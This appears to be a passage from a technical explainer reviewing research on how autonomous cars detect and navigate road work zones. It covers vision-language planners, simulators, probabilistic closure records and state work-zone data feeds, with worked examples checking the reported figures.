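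Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning, but a single network's own score was not. Four seconds is a fair amount of time in a town, but at the Xiaomi SU7's 116 km/h a car travels 129 metres in that time, slightly less than the 139 metres that a driver with average reactions needs to stop after a warning.

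In a second version of the method, the car asks an expert what to do whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, then updates its networks with the answer. The car succeeded more often on the hardest scenes as it received more of these corrections. The updated version got through some scenes that the original had detected as unfamiliar but failed to drive. Filos and colleagues acknowledged that their method can need many examples and that networks updated this way tend to forget what they learned before. For example, a car that learned to enter the oncoming lane at one work zone would still have to remember to stay out of that lane everywhere else.

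The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which answered immediately. In a driverless car, the answer might come from remote assistance. If the Waymo in Austin had learned from the agent who wrongly told it that no school bus was signalling, it could have repeated the mistake at the next bus.

A coned-off lane may be especially hard for this approach because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If all three networks in the example have learned that clear, well-painted asphalt is safe, they might all score driving straight ahead at −1. The variance would then be zero, and the car would neither slow down nor request help.

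The newer models tested in *Fail2Drive* still had difficulty stopping when in doubt. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales, so the only right action was to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's score was 69.5 per cent lower than on the paired routes, and TransFuser++'s was 26.7 per cent lower. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed and hit it. These results don't show whether a group of disagreeing networks would have done better.

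## Vision-language models that reason about cones

Imitation learning needs recordings of drivers at many closures, and these are scarce. A vision-language model might need fewer because it trains on huge amounts of text and pictures from the web, including much of what people have written about roadworks. It may have learned that a row of cones closes a lane before it trains on any driving. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *SteerVLA* that rare situations often call for common sense and social norms that are hard to infer from a camera image, and that pretrained models already encode some of this knowledge. Li Auto and Geely are building vision-language models into their driving systems, according to Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*.

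In the main ROADWork experiments, vision-language models only described pictures. Later studies use them to predict a path, as a list of points in the image, and compare it with the path a human driver took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between each predicted point and the matching point on the driver's path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. If three points are off by 10, 20 and 60 pixels, the ADE is 30 pixels and the FDE is 60.

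### Six models on real work zones

In October 2025, Liao and colleagues tested six models on ROADWork. Three were general models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL), which the team ran through OpenEMMA, a framework for producing driving paths with such models. The other three (DriveLM, SimLingo and RoboTron-Drive) are built for driving. The team counted a predicted path as a failure if its average displacement error (ADE) was over 50 pixels and its final displacement error (FDE) was over 100 pixels. They counted a scenario as a failure if more than half of its cases failed.

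| Model | Failed scenarios | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 822 | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 886 | 75.9% |
| RoboTron-Drive | 895 | 76.6% |
| DriveLM | 902 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 911 | 80.0% |
| SimLingo | 957 | 81.9% |

In their abstract, Liao and colleagues give a failure rate of 68.0 per cent, which is lower than any figure in the table. They don't explain the difference, but both can be right because the abstract counts cases and the table counts scenarios. For example, the six models failed an average of 77 per cent of scenarios. If 85 per cent of the cases in those scenarios failed, and 11 per cent of the cases in the rest, the overall failure rate for cases would be 68 per cent.

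These rates are alarming, but the study has no simple baseline to show how hard the task was. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later supplied one on the same dataset. A program that merely continued the car's current motion had an average ADE of 21.5 pixels, and a small version of Qwen2.5-VL with no training on roadworks had 25.8, both well below the 50-pixel limit. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues gave every model the first quarter of the driver's path, while Liao and colleagues don't mention doing so. Some of the failures Liao and colleagues found may therefore have occurred because the model couldn't convert a picture into coordinates, however well it understood the cones.

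The baseline result also weakens the original hope, because a general model trained on data from the web did worse on Liu and colleagues' test than a program that ignored the picture.

### Eight patterns of failure

Liao and colleagues looked for common features in the images on which all six models failed. They turned each image into a graph of the work-zone objects that a detector found, recording each object's lane and its direction and distance from the car. An algorithm grouped similar graphs into ten clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight patterns. Each pattern has rules for what the car should do.

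| Pattern | Correct response | Average ADE of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Many cones or drums on the sidewalk | Keep to the middle of the lane | 172 |
| Dead end | Turn to avoid the work zone | 258 |
| Large work vehicles | Keep to the lane, then go around | 151 |
| Borrowing another lane | Go around, then return to the original lane | 176 |
| Lane shift | Drive through the zone, then return to the centre | 200 |
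| Overreaction to signs | Follow the sign, then return to the centre | 161 |
| Speeding up at the exit | Follow the car in front, in lane | 172 |
| Turning through the zone | Drive through, keeping to the lane | 247 |

Cones on the sidewalk and cones around a blocked lane can produce similar graphs, but the car should carry on in the first case and go around in the second. A model that swerves away from cones on the sidewalk has recognised them but misinterpreted them. The cause is less clear for most of the other patterns, because their names describe the scene and give little indication of where the model went wrong.

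### Storing past failures as code

Liao and colleagues' remedy, REACT-Drive, does most of its processing before the car sets off. For each recorded failure, a vision-language model receives the image, the failed path and the human driver's path. The model fills in a short form that includes whether the car may cross the work zone, which side to pass on, and whether to return to the original lane afterwards. It then writes two short programs, one that marks parts of the road as off limits and one that picks a destination.

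An automatic check runs the code and tests whether the destination lies on or near drivable road and close to where the human went. If it doesn't, the model gets the error and tries again. The code goes into a database once it passes or the model runs out of attempts, so the database can contain code that never passed.

On the road, the system searches the database for a similar scene. It computes three similarity scores, one for the kinds of object and their relations, one for their average depth, and one for their positions in the image. If a stored scene scores at least 0.8 on all three, the system runs that scene's code and smooths the result into a path of 20 points. Otherwise the vision-language model plans the path from scratch.

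REACT-Drive's average ADE over the eight patterns was 54.7 pixels, which Liao and colleagues describe as a roughly threefold reduction. The exact reduction is uncertain because they list 54.7 for Qwen2.5-VL in one table, but in another they list it for GPT-4o and give 86.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. Without REACT-Drive, Qwen2.5-VL averaged about 146, so its error fell by a factor of either 2.7 or 1.7.

Even the better result narrowly fails the study's own test, because the average FDE was 101.6. The averages for five of the eight patterns exceeded both limits. When the car had to borrow another lane, 17 per cent of the paths still collided with something, the same share as for Qwen2.5-VL alone. Liao and colleagues suggest that a correct path in these cases sometimes has to pass close to work-zone objects.

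Liao and colleagues also tried ordinary training, fitting Qwen2.5-VL directly to ROADWork. Oddly, they report that this made its average ADE worse, at 208 pixels compared with 146 without the training. Other teams have found that training on ROADWork reduces the error a lot, so this version was probably a weak baseline.

Liao and colleagues also tested REACT-Drive on 100 images from 15 work zones, on which two of the researchers drew the correct paths. Its ADE was 64.3 pixels, compared with 127.7 for GPT-4o, and none of its paths collided, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-4o's. This is useful evidence that the method copes with new places. The researchers describe the test as using a real vehicle, but the system never drove a car, because they considered that too dangerous.

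### Does an old failure help with a new one?

A database of known failures might fix only the failures it contains, like the repairs after which Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. To test this, Liao and colleagues left one pattern, turning through a work zone, out of the database and added the other seven step by step.

| Failures in the database | FDE on turns through a work zone |
|---|---|
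| None (Qwen2.5-VL alone) | 487 |
| One other pattern | 703 |
| All seven other patterns | 275 |
| All eight patterns | 127 |

Related failures help. With seven patterns in the database, the error was a little over half the model's error without a database, but still more than twice the error when the database contained the right pattern. With only one pattern stored, the result was worse than with no database, presumably because the system applied a rule that didn't fit.

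The held-out pattern was also only partly new, because its two rules, to drive through the zone and to keep to the lane, both occur in the other seven patterns. The test shows that the system can combine known rules in a new way. A flagger's hand signal or a police traffic break would need a rule that isn't in the database, and the similarity search might still return an existing rule. The search compares which kinds of object and relation are present but doesn't count them, so a few stray cones to the right of the car can match a long row that closes the lane.

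### Training a model to give reasons

In *WorkDrive* (July 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi's car division object that REACT-Drive corrects a model's paths without improving the model. They argue that vision-language models detect cones well enough but base their plans on more familiar things, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. *WorkDrive* tries to correct this with training examples that explain the driver's choice.

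ROADWork has no such explanations, so the team generated them. Separate vision programs listed the objects in each image, with their positions and rough distances, and marked which ones lay along the path the driver then took. A large language model (GPT-5.2 in the best version) used this list to write the labels in steps:

1. From images before and after the moment in question, it chose the driver's decision from 28 categories, such as slowing down or merging left.
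2. From the earlier images and the object list, it picked out the likely causes.
3. It combined the two into a sentence of the form "decision because of key factors".
4. GPT-5.2 scored the result, and the team kept only labels with at least 8 points out of 10.

The second step hid the later images to keep the model from working backwards from what the driver did. This only partly worked, because the model already had the decision, and the object list depended on the driver's later path. The labels are plausible explanations, but the drivers were not asked to confirm them.

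The team then trained Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters, to output a reason, one of five manoeuvres (straight, left, right, sharp left, sharp right) and 15 path points. After this came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Here it generated four answers per example, and the reward depended on whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre. To classify the path, the team averaged the sine of the angle by which it turns from each step to the next:

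below 0.03: straight

0.03 to 0.08: left or right

0.08 and above: sharp left or sharp right

A match earns 1 point, the right direction with the wrong sharpness earns 0.5, and anything else earns nothing. If the model outputs "left" and draws a path that averages 0.05 to the left, it gets the full point. If the average is 0.10, it gets half a point.

| Version of the model | ADE | Paths that hit something |
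|---|---|---|
| No training on roadworks | 18.05 | 19.0% |
| Trained on drivers' paths only | 12.10 | 14.7% |
| Also outputs reasons | 11.87 | 12.3% |
| Also outputs a manoeuvre | 11.01 | 11.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 7.0% |

The headline figures are measured against the second row, the same model trained on the same roads without reasons. Reasons and manoeuvres together cut its ADE by 9.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning cut the remaining ADE by another 3.0 per cent. The collision rate fell from 14.7 to 7.0 per cent.

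The last step's success is surprising because the reward doesn't depend on whether the path is right. A model that outputs "straight" and drives straight into a closed lane earns the full point. Perhaps the reward discouraged erratic paths, which would also explain why collisions fell much more than the average error. Before this step, about one path in five contradicted the stated manoeuvre, and afterwards none did. That agreement proves little, since the model could have changed either its paths or its stated manoeuvres to make them match.

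### Choosing among ready-made paths

SAGE, an October 2026 system from Liu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the language model a smaller role. A conventional path-prediction network first draws 120 candidate paths. All of them are based on the road surface, and half also take into account the cones, barriers and signs. A second program then ranks the paths by features such as curvature and distance from the nearest cones.

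In 87 per cent of the test cases, at least one candidate was within 10 pixels of the driver's path on average, but the system chose poorly among the candidates. The best candidate had a mean average displacement error (ADE) of 6.0 pixels, while the one ranked first had 12.9, so poor ranking accounted for more than half of the error.

This is where the language model comes in. The team trained a small one to output whether the lane is closed, which side the hazard is on, a manoeuvre and a path. The car doesn't follow that path. SAGE uses it to rank the candidates a second time, by their distance from it, and combines the two rankings:

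score = 0.7 × geometric rank + 0.3 × rank by closeness to the language model's path

Each rank is scaled from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst, and SAGE picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose candidate A ranks first geometrically and 60th by closeness, while B ranks tenth geometrically and first by closeness. A scores 0.3 × 59/119 = 0.15 and B scores 0.7 × 9/119 = 0.05, so SAGE picks B.

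Finally, SAGE checks whether its chosen path enters the work area, crosses the cones, or ends on the side the language model labeled hazardous. If the path does any of these, SAGE switches to the best-ranked candidate that does none of them, provided that candidate is close to the original choice.

Liu and colleagues report that SAGE reduced ADE by 8.3 per cent (to 11.8 pixels) and FDE by 12.0 per cent compared with the geometric ranking alone. The share of paths with a serious fault, such as hitting a worker or a barrier, fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. On 137 difficult images, where carrying on would have caused such a fault, the share fell from 34 to 24 per cent.

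The part of the check that detects crossings can miss a path between widely spaced cones, because it enlarges the outline of each cone by about 19 pixels but doesn't join the cones into a line. If the path ends on the closed side, the third part of the check may still catch it, but only if the language model has named the correct side. When the model named a side, it agreed with a human description 93 per cent of the time.

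### Better reasoning or more practice?

About four-fifths of WorkDrive's improvement came from training on drivers' paths alone, which cut the error by 5.95 pixels. Reasons, manoeuvres and reinforcement learning together cut it by another 1.42 pixels.

The written reasons on their own made a difference of only 0.23 pixels, or 1.9 per cent. Jiang and colleagues didn't report a version that outputs a manoeuvre without a reason, so the rest of the 9.0 per cent might have come from the manoeuvre alone. They also didn't give margins of error. Liu and colleagues tested SAGE on a similar number of images and reported a gain of 1.11 pixels from their language model's path, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 1.70. With a similar margin of error, a difference of 0.23 pixels could easily be due to chance.

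The list of detected objects may have helped. When GPT-5.2 wrote the training labels without it, the finished model's error was 11.08 instead of 10.68. But this is stronger evidence that the list improved the labels than that it helped the model reason better while driving.

SAGE provides stronger evidence that a language model helps specifically in work zones. It reduced the path error by 3.8 pixels where the driver left the current heading, compared with 0.4 elsewhere. In scenes with few signs of roadworks, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But the language model was trained on 17,260 examples from ROADWork's training videos, while the path-drawing network was trained on 3,117, so some of the advantage may again come from additional training data.

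A description of the scene wasn't enough either. Liu and colleagues gave two other driving models a human-written description of each work zone. Even after training on ROADWork, about 5 per cent of the paths from both models had serious faults, compared with 2.4 per cent for a planner that used no language and received only a map of the drivable surface.

Researchers could test whether the reasoning affects the path by changing the words and keeping the picture the same. If they change "cones close the right lane" to "cones close the left lane" and the path doesn't move, the model was not using the text. The test is needed because a model can learn to produce good explanations and good paths from different cues, which is a form of the causal confusion that affects imitation learning. Until someone runs it on WorkDrive, the safest interpretation is that most of the benefit comes from training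 on work zones, that committing to a manoeuvre probably helps a little, and that the effect of the written reasons is unproven.

### What pixel errors leave out

The same pixel error can be trivial or dangerous, depending on how far away it is. For ROADWork's images, the sideways error on the road is roughly

error in metres = error in pixels × distance in metres / 2,059

where 2,059 is the focal length in pixels that Liu and colleagues use. Fifty pixels is 24 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and 2.4 metres at 100. The first is harmless in most lanes, and the second can put the car among the workers. An average over the whole path mixes the two.

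Liu and colleagues also converted paths to metres, using the known height of drums to estimate the scale. In one scene, a car on the chosen path would have overlapped a marker post by 48 centimetres. A common test of whether a car is in its lane allows an error of 1.83 metres, half the width of the lane, so a path can pass that test even if the car would hit a marker post.

The scores don't account for speed, because ROADWork's paths have no times attached. A car that creeps past a crew gets the same score as one that passes at 65 mph if both follow the same line. The acceleration that Elliot Slade described in his Waymo would not have lowered the car's score.

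Models also get help that a car on the road wouldn't have. Jiang and colleagues describe the five path points in the input as recent motion, but Liu and colleagues say they are the first stretch of the path the driver took after the picture was taken. That makes sense, because a forward-facing camera can't show where the car has already been. The model therefore starts with part of the answer, and in a tight work zone those first metres may reveal which way the driver went.

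Collision rates based on images are also rough. In Liu and colleagues' test, 220 of the 2,306 human paths failed the safety checks, usually, it seems, because drivers pass close to cones and vehicles. Liu and colleagues excluded these cases when they calculated collisions and serious faults. Jiang and colleagues give no collision rate for human drivers, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 7.0 per cent reflects real danger.

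Above all, these tests are open-loop, so a safe path that differs from the one the driver happened to choose counts as an error.

### Letting the model drive

In February 2026, Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA in the CARLA simulator. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the system controlled the simulated car and its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. SteerVLA consists of two small vision-language models. The first describes the other road users and then writes an instruction, for example to accelerate cautiously and move slightly left to avoid a construction site. The second receives the camera image and the instruction, but not the description, and outputs the path and speed.

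Over 220 routes, SteerVLA had a driving score of 90.7, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, on which the second model was built. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. On the ten routes with construction zones, the gap was much larger, 96.5 to 62.7.

With the same training labels, splitting the job between two models accounted for 2.9 points of the 4.8-point overall gain. More detailed instructions and written descriptions added the other 1.9, but Gao and colleagues introduced them together, so their separate effects are unknown. The researchers didn't break down the construction-zone result this way.

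Ten routes is a small test, and success in CARLA may not carry over to real roads. SimLingo, the strongest of the earlier models in this test, had the highest failure rate of the six models tested on Liao and colleagues' real images. Gerstenecker and colleagues also showed that a model can master CARLA's construction scenes by relying on a particular arrangement of props. Removing the cones or the sign from the ten routes would show whether SteerVLA does the same.

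SteerVLA also recovers poorly from its own errors. For example, it may be unable to get back to safety after changing lanes too early. Gao and colleagues blame the training data, which is mostly expert driving. DAgger was designed to address the same problem.

### Three seconds at freeway speed

A correct answer is of little use if it arrives after the car has passed the cones. The times below come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

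| Output | Time | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| REACT-Drive, stored code | 0.58 s | 17 m |
| SAGE, lane status and manoeuvre | 0.71 s | 21 m |
| SteerVLA, one decision | 2.51 s | 73 m |
| SAGE, complete language-model output | 3.08 s | 90 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL trained by Liao and colleagues | 17.9 s | 520 m |

REACT-Drive is fast because it runs stored code instead of a large model. When no stored scene is similar enough, it has to wait for the vision-language model, so it is slowest in unfamiliar scenes.

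SteerVLA's result depends on a simulator that pauses while the model makes each decision. The model made 20 decisions per simulated second, so on a real road it would have 0.05 seconds for each one, but it needs about 50 times as long. Gao and colleagues did not try to make it faster because they tested it only in simulation.

SAGE handles the delay better because its geometric ranking supplies a path without waiting for the language model. But in the published tests, the language model's output was always based on the current image. On a freeway, it would be based on an image from three seconds earlier, and the car would have covered more than a third of the 780-foot taper since then. If the car waited for the complete output and then braked fully, it would travel about 143 metres before stopping. At that distance, a 28-inch cone is only about 10 pixels tall in a ROADWork image.

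The model's three-second response time matters less if it can start earlier. At 65 mph, a car passes the first warning sign that FHWA recommends about 54 seconds before it reaches the closure. If the camera can read the sign, the model has time for about 17 complete answers, but a police traffic break comes without this advance warning.

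## Simulated work zones and shared records of road closures

All of these models learn from recorded roadworks, but a single car encounters few work zones. A driver who passes one every week gets about 50 examples a year, many of them from the same site. Developers can add examples by generating work zones in a simulator. They can also pool reports from other cars, road crews and highway agencies, so that a car receives warning of a closure before reaching it.

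### Building work zones by hand

For WZPlanner, published in September 2026, Sahu and colleagues trained a path planner mostly on simulated roadworks. A person opens a town in the CARLA simulator, sets out cones or barriers in a layout based on transport authorities' specifications, marks the relevant lane lines and drives through once. Software then replays the scene by day, at dusk and at night, in wet and dry conditions, and with different equipment, recording camera and laser data each time. It also labels the frames and drops any boundary point hidden from the camera. This produced 149,478 labelled frames.

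BoundaryFormer++, the successor to the team's BoundaryFormer network, draws the same three kinds of line, up to 100 metres ahead. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted lines that are correct with the share of true lines the model finds. A predicted line counts as correct if it is within half a metre of the true one on average.

| Camera-only version | Familiar simulated towns | New simulated towns | Real road at night, after retraining |
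|---|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | 97.2 | 51.5 | 89.5 |
| Edges of the work zone | 71.5 | 17.4 | 50.9 |
| Path to drive | 96.7 | 40.0 | 99.0 |

In the new towns, the score for work-zone edges fell by three-quarters, partly because the model drew many edges in roughly the right place but with too little confidence for the rest of the system to use them. In one town, lowering the minimum confidence from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score from 8 to 36 without changing any of the lines.

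For the last column, the team retrained the planner on three recordings of real roadworks and tested it on a fourth. It scored 99.0 for the path but only about half marks for the edges of the work zone, so the path probably didn't depend much on the cones. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the real paths are easier than the simulated ones. They don't report results for a planner trained only on the real frames, so we can't tell how much the simulator helped on real roads.

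The planner has only driven in the CARLA simulator. Over 228 runs, the version with laser data had a driving score of 64.5, compared with 60.5 for SimLingo, which had not trained on these work zones. SimLingo completed more runs perfectly (87 against 76). An analysis of 64 layouts put the new planner's lead at 5.0 points, with a plausible range from −2.9 to 13.0, so the lead could be due to chance. The new planner had fewer collisions (47 against 71), but it also had a separate laser-based speed control that brakes for anything in the car's path, though not for an empty closed lane. The target speed was about 20 mph, so these runs are poor evidence of how the planner would handle a freeway.

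### Adding simulated data to real data

WorkIng, the October 2026 dataset from Xie and colleagues, allows a better test because the team trained the same planners on real data, simulated data and both. The real data covers 32 kilometres of driving, by day and night, back and forth through one stretch of German motorway where crews had closed a whole carriageway and moved its traffic to the other side.

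The simulated part has six layouts, such as a single closed lane or a sideways shift. Each layout has one version where the car has a clear view and another where a vehicle ahead hides the signs and barriers. Each version also has a mirror image, which makes 24 scenarios. A setting swaps the signs, cones and lane markings to match one of six national or regional standards.

The table gives the results on the real motorway for a planner called VAD. The path error is the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's position half a second, one second and two seconds ahead.

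| Training data | Path error, day | Path error, night | Planned paths that hit something, day | Same, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.62 m | 0.94 m | 1.87% | 2.16% |
| Simulated only | 8.32 m | 9.33 m | 6.78% | 5.82% |
| Both | 0.53 m | 0.83 m | 1.09% | 1.78% |

Training in simulation alone did not work here. An error of eight metres within two seconds is too large to come only from choosing the wrong lane, and much of it may come from driving at the wrong speed. The real car drove at about 67 km/h by day, and a planner that followed the perfect line at two-thirds of that speed would already be about 7 metres off on average. So the simulated training may have taught VAD the wrong speed more than the wrong side of the cones. The appearance of the simulated images was also a problem, at least for cameras. The camera-only detector scored 37 out of 100 by day after training on real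 images of this motorway, but 1 after training on simulated ones.

Adding simulated data to real data helped every time, cutting path error by 7 to 15 per cent and collisions by 18 to 45 per cent across VAD and a second planner, UniAD. Simulated scenes may therefore be most useful for teaching a planner to keep its distance from barriers, once it has learned from real recordings how roads look and how fast cars go.

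The real training and test recordings come from the same few kilometres of roadworks. The experiment therefore shows that simulation helps at a site where the planner was trained, but not whether it helps at a new one, which is the reason for building a simulator. Xie and colleagues accept that using a single stretch of road is the main limitation, and explain that each site needs the construction authority's approval. The real-road tests were also open-loop, meaning that the planner's output did not control the car.

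### Generating scenes from video

In a hand-built simulator, someone has to model every cone. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented an alternative, the Waymo World Model. A world model is a neural network that generates how a scene looks and changes over time. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied collection of video. Waymo's version produces both camera images and laser data. A simulation can start as a replay of a real event and continue with generated images.

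A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that ordinary simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", but the new model can produce situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples are a tornado and an elephant. By then, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

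These are the company's claims about its own tool. Its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes later that year, so either the generated scenes did not include such closures or practising on them wasn't enough. Elephants are also an easier case than cones, since almost any response that avoids hitting the elephant is correct.

### Where the right answer comes from

A simulator can give a driving model practice in unfamiliar scenes, but the correct way to drive through them has to come from elsewhere. In WZPlanner, a person demonstrated it by driving each layout. WorkIng used a rule-based program, which Xie and colleagues extended to follow boundaries marked by cones and to merge when temporary signs require it. A model trained on that program's driving can at best learn the meanings of cones and signs that the programmers wrote into its rules.

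A simulator covers only the objects and layouts its makers included. The nine kinds of object in WZPlanner's scenes are cones, drums, panels, fences and barriers, so training on them could not teach a planner what a flagger's paddle means. None of WorkIng's six layouts is a closed freeway ramp, the kind of closure Waymo's cars drove past in Phoenix. A world model trained on video has a wider range, but it generates what usually appears in videos. It could produce a convincing freeway with a coned-off lane, but somebody would still have to mark that lane as closed before a planner could learn from it.

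Simulators are still useful for teaching rules that are already exact. An engineer can build the 780-foot taper with its 13 cones, put a slow queue beside an empty closed lane, remove the signs, and let the car drive into the closure repeatedly until it learns to avoid it. Simulation works worst for signals that nobody thought to include, which are the ones a fleet most needs help with.

### A probability of roadworks for every stretch of road

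Shared records describe real closures rather than simulated ones. In 2012, *Can Priors Be Trusted?*, by Mathibela, Osborne and colleagues, described an Oxford system that estimated the probability of roadworks at each point along a route. The system started with a low probability, since most roads are open. It then added sightings from the car's camera, using seven detectors for objects such as cones, barriers and "keep left" signs. It also used the county council's website, which gave a location for each set of roadworks but not its length or layout.

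Because roadworks extend along a road, a cone at one point also raised the system's estimated probability of roadworks for the next few metres. The team compared two ways of doing this. A hidden Markov model divides the route into steps, and a Gaussian process treats the probability as a smooth curve. On simulated trips assembled from real photographs, both learned to ignore a wrong council notice, the Gaussian process by the third pass and the hidden Markov model by the fifth.

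On a real site about 600 metres long, the Gaussian process again overcame an inaccurate notice, but the improvement from pass to pass was less clear. Mathibela and colleagues suggest that the light stayed much the same on every pass, so the detectors kept making the same mistakes. If a shadow misleads a detector, driving past it again in the same light adds little information.

A simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the sources combine. It uses odds, the probability of a closure divided by the probability of no closure, because each piece of evidence multiplies them. Suppose 1 lane in 100 is closed, and a council notice is 50 times as likely for a closed lane as for an open one. A passing car's detector reports cones on 80 per cent of passes if the lane is closed and on 8 per cent if it is open, so a report of cones multiplies the odds by 10.

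before any evidence: 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101, or 1%

after the notice: 0.0101 × 50 = 0.505, or 34%

after one car reports cones: 0.505 × 10 = 5.05, or 83%

after a second: 5.05 × 10 = 50.5, or 98%

If the notice was wrong and the cars detect nothing, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.92, or about 0.22. The probability falls from 34 per cent to 10 and then to about 2. (In the Oxford tests the council had the system's complete trust, which would make a notice impossible to overrule in this simple version. Their models allow for noise in each observation, so contrary sightings could still win.)

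### When the crew moves the cones overnight

The same arithmetic goes badly wrong if the road changes. Suppose there is no notice, and five cars pass on Monday. All five detect cones in the right lane and none in the left. Overnight the crew reopens the right lane and closes the left one. On Tuesday every car's detector is correct, and the record changes like this:

| Cars so far on Tuesday | Recorded probability that the right lane is closed (it is open) | Recorded probability that the left lane is closed (it is) |
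|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 69% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 10% | 83% |

After four correct reports, the record still favours the lane full of cones. More passes on Monday would have made this worse by adding old evidence for Tuesday's reports to outweigh.

The remedy is to let old evidence fade. If lanes at an active site change status on one night in five, the system can adjust each probability before Tuesday's first car:

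new probability = 0.8 × old + 0.2 × (1 − old)

The right lane then starts the day at 80 per cent and the left at 20. After a single car, the left lane is at 71 per cent and the right at 46, so the record favours the correct lane. But the same adjustment on an ordinary street would give every lane a 20 per cent chance of being closed each morning. The system therefore needs data on where crews are working to set how quickly old reports lose weight. The Oxford system had no time dimension, which Mathibela and colleagues left for future work.

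### Other cars as evidence

A car can also learn from the traffic in front of it. *Detecting and Responding to Traffic Redirection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Silver and Chaudhari, 2023), a European patent that Waymo owns and first applied for in 2017, describes software that groups cones into rows and looks for corridors between them that aren't on the map. If the software finds more than one, it has to decide which carries traffic in the car's direction.

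Other vehicles help the car choose between corridors. If a vehicle is coming towards it through the left-hand corridor, that one is for oncoming traffic and the right-hand one is probably correct. A stopped vehicle suggests that its corridor is blocked. The software can also work out which corridor an oncoming driver would obviously choose, and rule that one out. It can read nearby signs and check for a trench or an unpaved surface. If the car still can't decide, it asks a person working remotely, and if that person is unsure too, it turns round or takes another route.

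One oncoming car is strong evidence, because drivers very rarely go the wrong way through roadworks. Cars staying out of a lane are much weaker evidence, as the calculations on constraint inference showed. A works truck could mislead the software by driving along a closed lane in the normal direction.

The method also depends on grouping the cones correctly first. The patent's main test groups two cones if the car can't fit between them. That works for closely spaced cones on a city street, but on a freeway taper it would leave 13 separate cones, much as the Berlin system's spacing rule would. Silver and Chaudhari also mention cones placed "in a way as to form a barrier", but don't explain how software should recognise one. Waymo's cars drove between widely spaced cones in May 2026. The match with the patent may be a coincidence, because a patent isn't evidence of what software a company's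 cars run.

Silver and Chaudhari also propose that cars share their sensor data and records of how they responded. A car crossing an intersection might detect a "wrong way" sign down the side street, which would help the next car that turns into it. Templeton argued in his Robohub essay that only the first connected car to encounter a change would have no warning of it, because that car would report the change at once and a crew could correct the map within minutes.

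Sharing records works if the first car recognises the closure. If it classes the lane as open and drives through without hitting anything, it reports the lane as open to the next car. Cars running the same software would then confirm one another's mistake. A safer system would share the raw images, or at least give ten identical reports from one fleet much less weight than ten independent ones.

### Closure feeds

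Road agencies often know where closures are because they approved them. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common US format for publishing this information so that software can read it. U.S. DOT, the federal transportation department, counts 35 states that publish work-zone data in this format or its successor, Connected Work Zones, which became an official standard in 2025. Colorado was the first state to switch to the new standard, followed by Massachusetts and Illinois, according to the Volpe Center, the department's research centre.

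Thirty-five states make up 70 per cent of the total, but the feeds don't necessarily list 70 per cent of closures. Cities and counties also do roadworks on their own streets, and U.S. DOT lists feeds from only a few local bodies, such as St. Charles County in Missouri. A company also has to connect to each feed separately, and U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Feed Registry* notes that some don't offer direct access.

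Accuracy is harder to establish, and there seems to be no national figure for how often a feed matches conditions on the road. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) gives an example of a mismatch. A plan lists ten miles of night work from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. for three weeks. One night, the crew works on only three of those miles but doesn't finish until 6:30. A car that relied on the plan would avoid seven miles of open road all night, then treat the other three as open for half an hour while people were still working there.

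In a December 2025 survey by the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE, 2025), one agency said it kept its feed accurate mainly through good communication between contractors and its traffic control centre staff, which means someone has to remember to call. Some arrow boards and work vehicles remove that step by reporting their own status and position, but the agency had them at only a limited number of sites.

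### How far to rely on a feed

There is still a strong case for using feeds, because a car that already has the closure on its map doesn't have to work out what the cones mean. The car gets the information miles ahead, even in fog or at night, so it can take another road instead of merging at the last moment. Waymo's June remedy included better use of information about planned closures.

The main danger is in how the software treats a missing entry. In the earlier example, 1 lane in 100 is closed and a report of cones multiplies the odds of a closure by 10. Without a feed, a car that detects cones therefore calculates a 9 per cent probability of a closure. It stops because this is above the 5 per cent threshold from the earlier city-street example.

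Now suppose the car has a feed that its engineers believe lists 90 per cent of closures, and this lane isn't listed. The odds that the lane is closed fall to a tenth of what they were, the probability drops to 1 per cent, and the car drives on past the same cones. That is reasonable if the 90 per cent figure is right. But if the feed lists only 30 per cent of closures in that city, the true probability is 6.6 per cent, and the car should have stopped. A feed that is good on state highways and poor on side streets could make a car worse at handling side streets than it was without the feed.

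Engineers can avoid this by measuring coverage for each type of road, or by using the feed only to rule out lanes. The car would then avoid any lane the feed lists as closed, but respond to cones in view exactly as if it had no feed. The drawback is that the car would take an unnecessary detour whenever a crew goes home early and nobody updates the entry.
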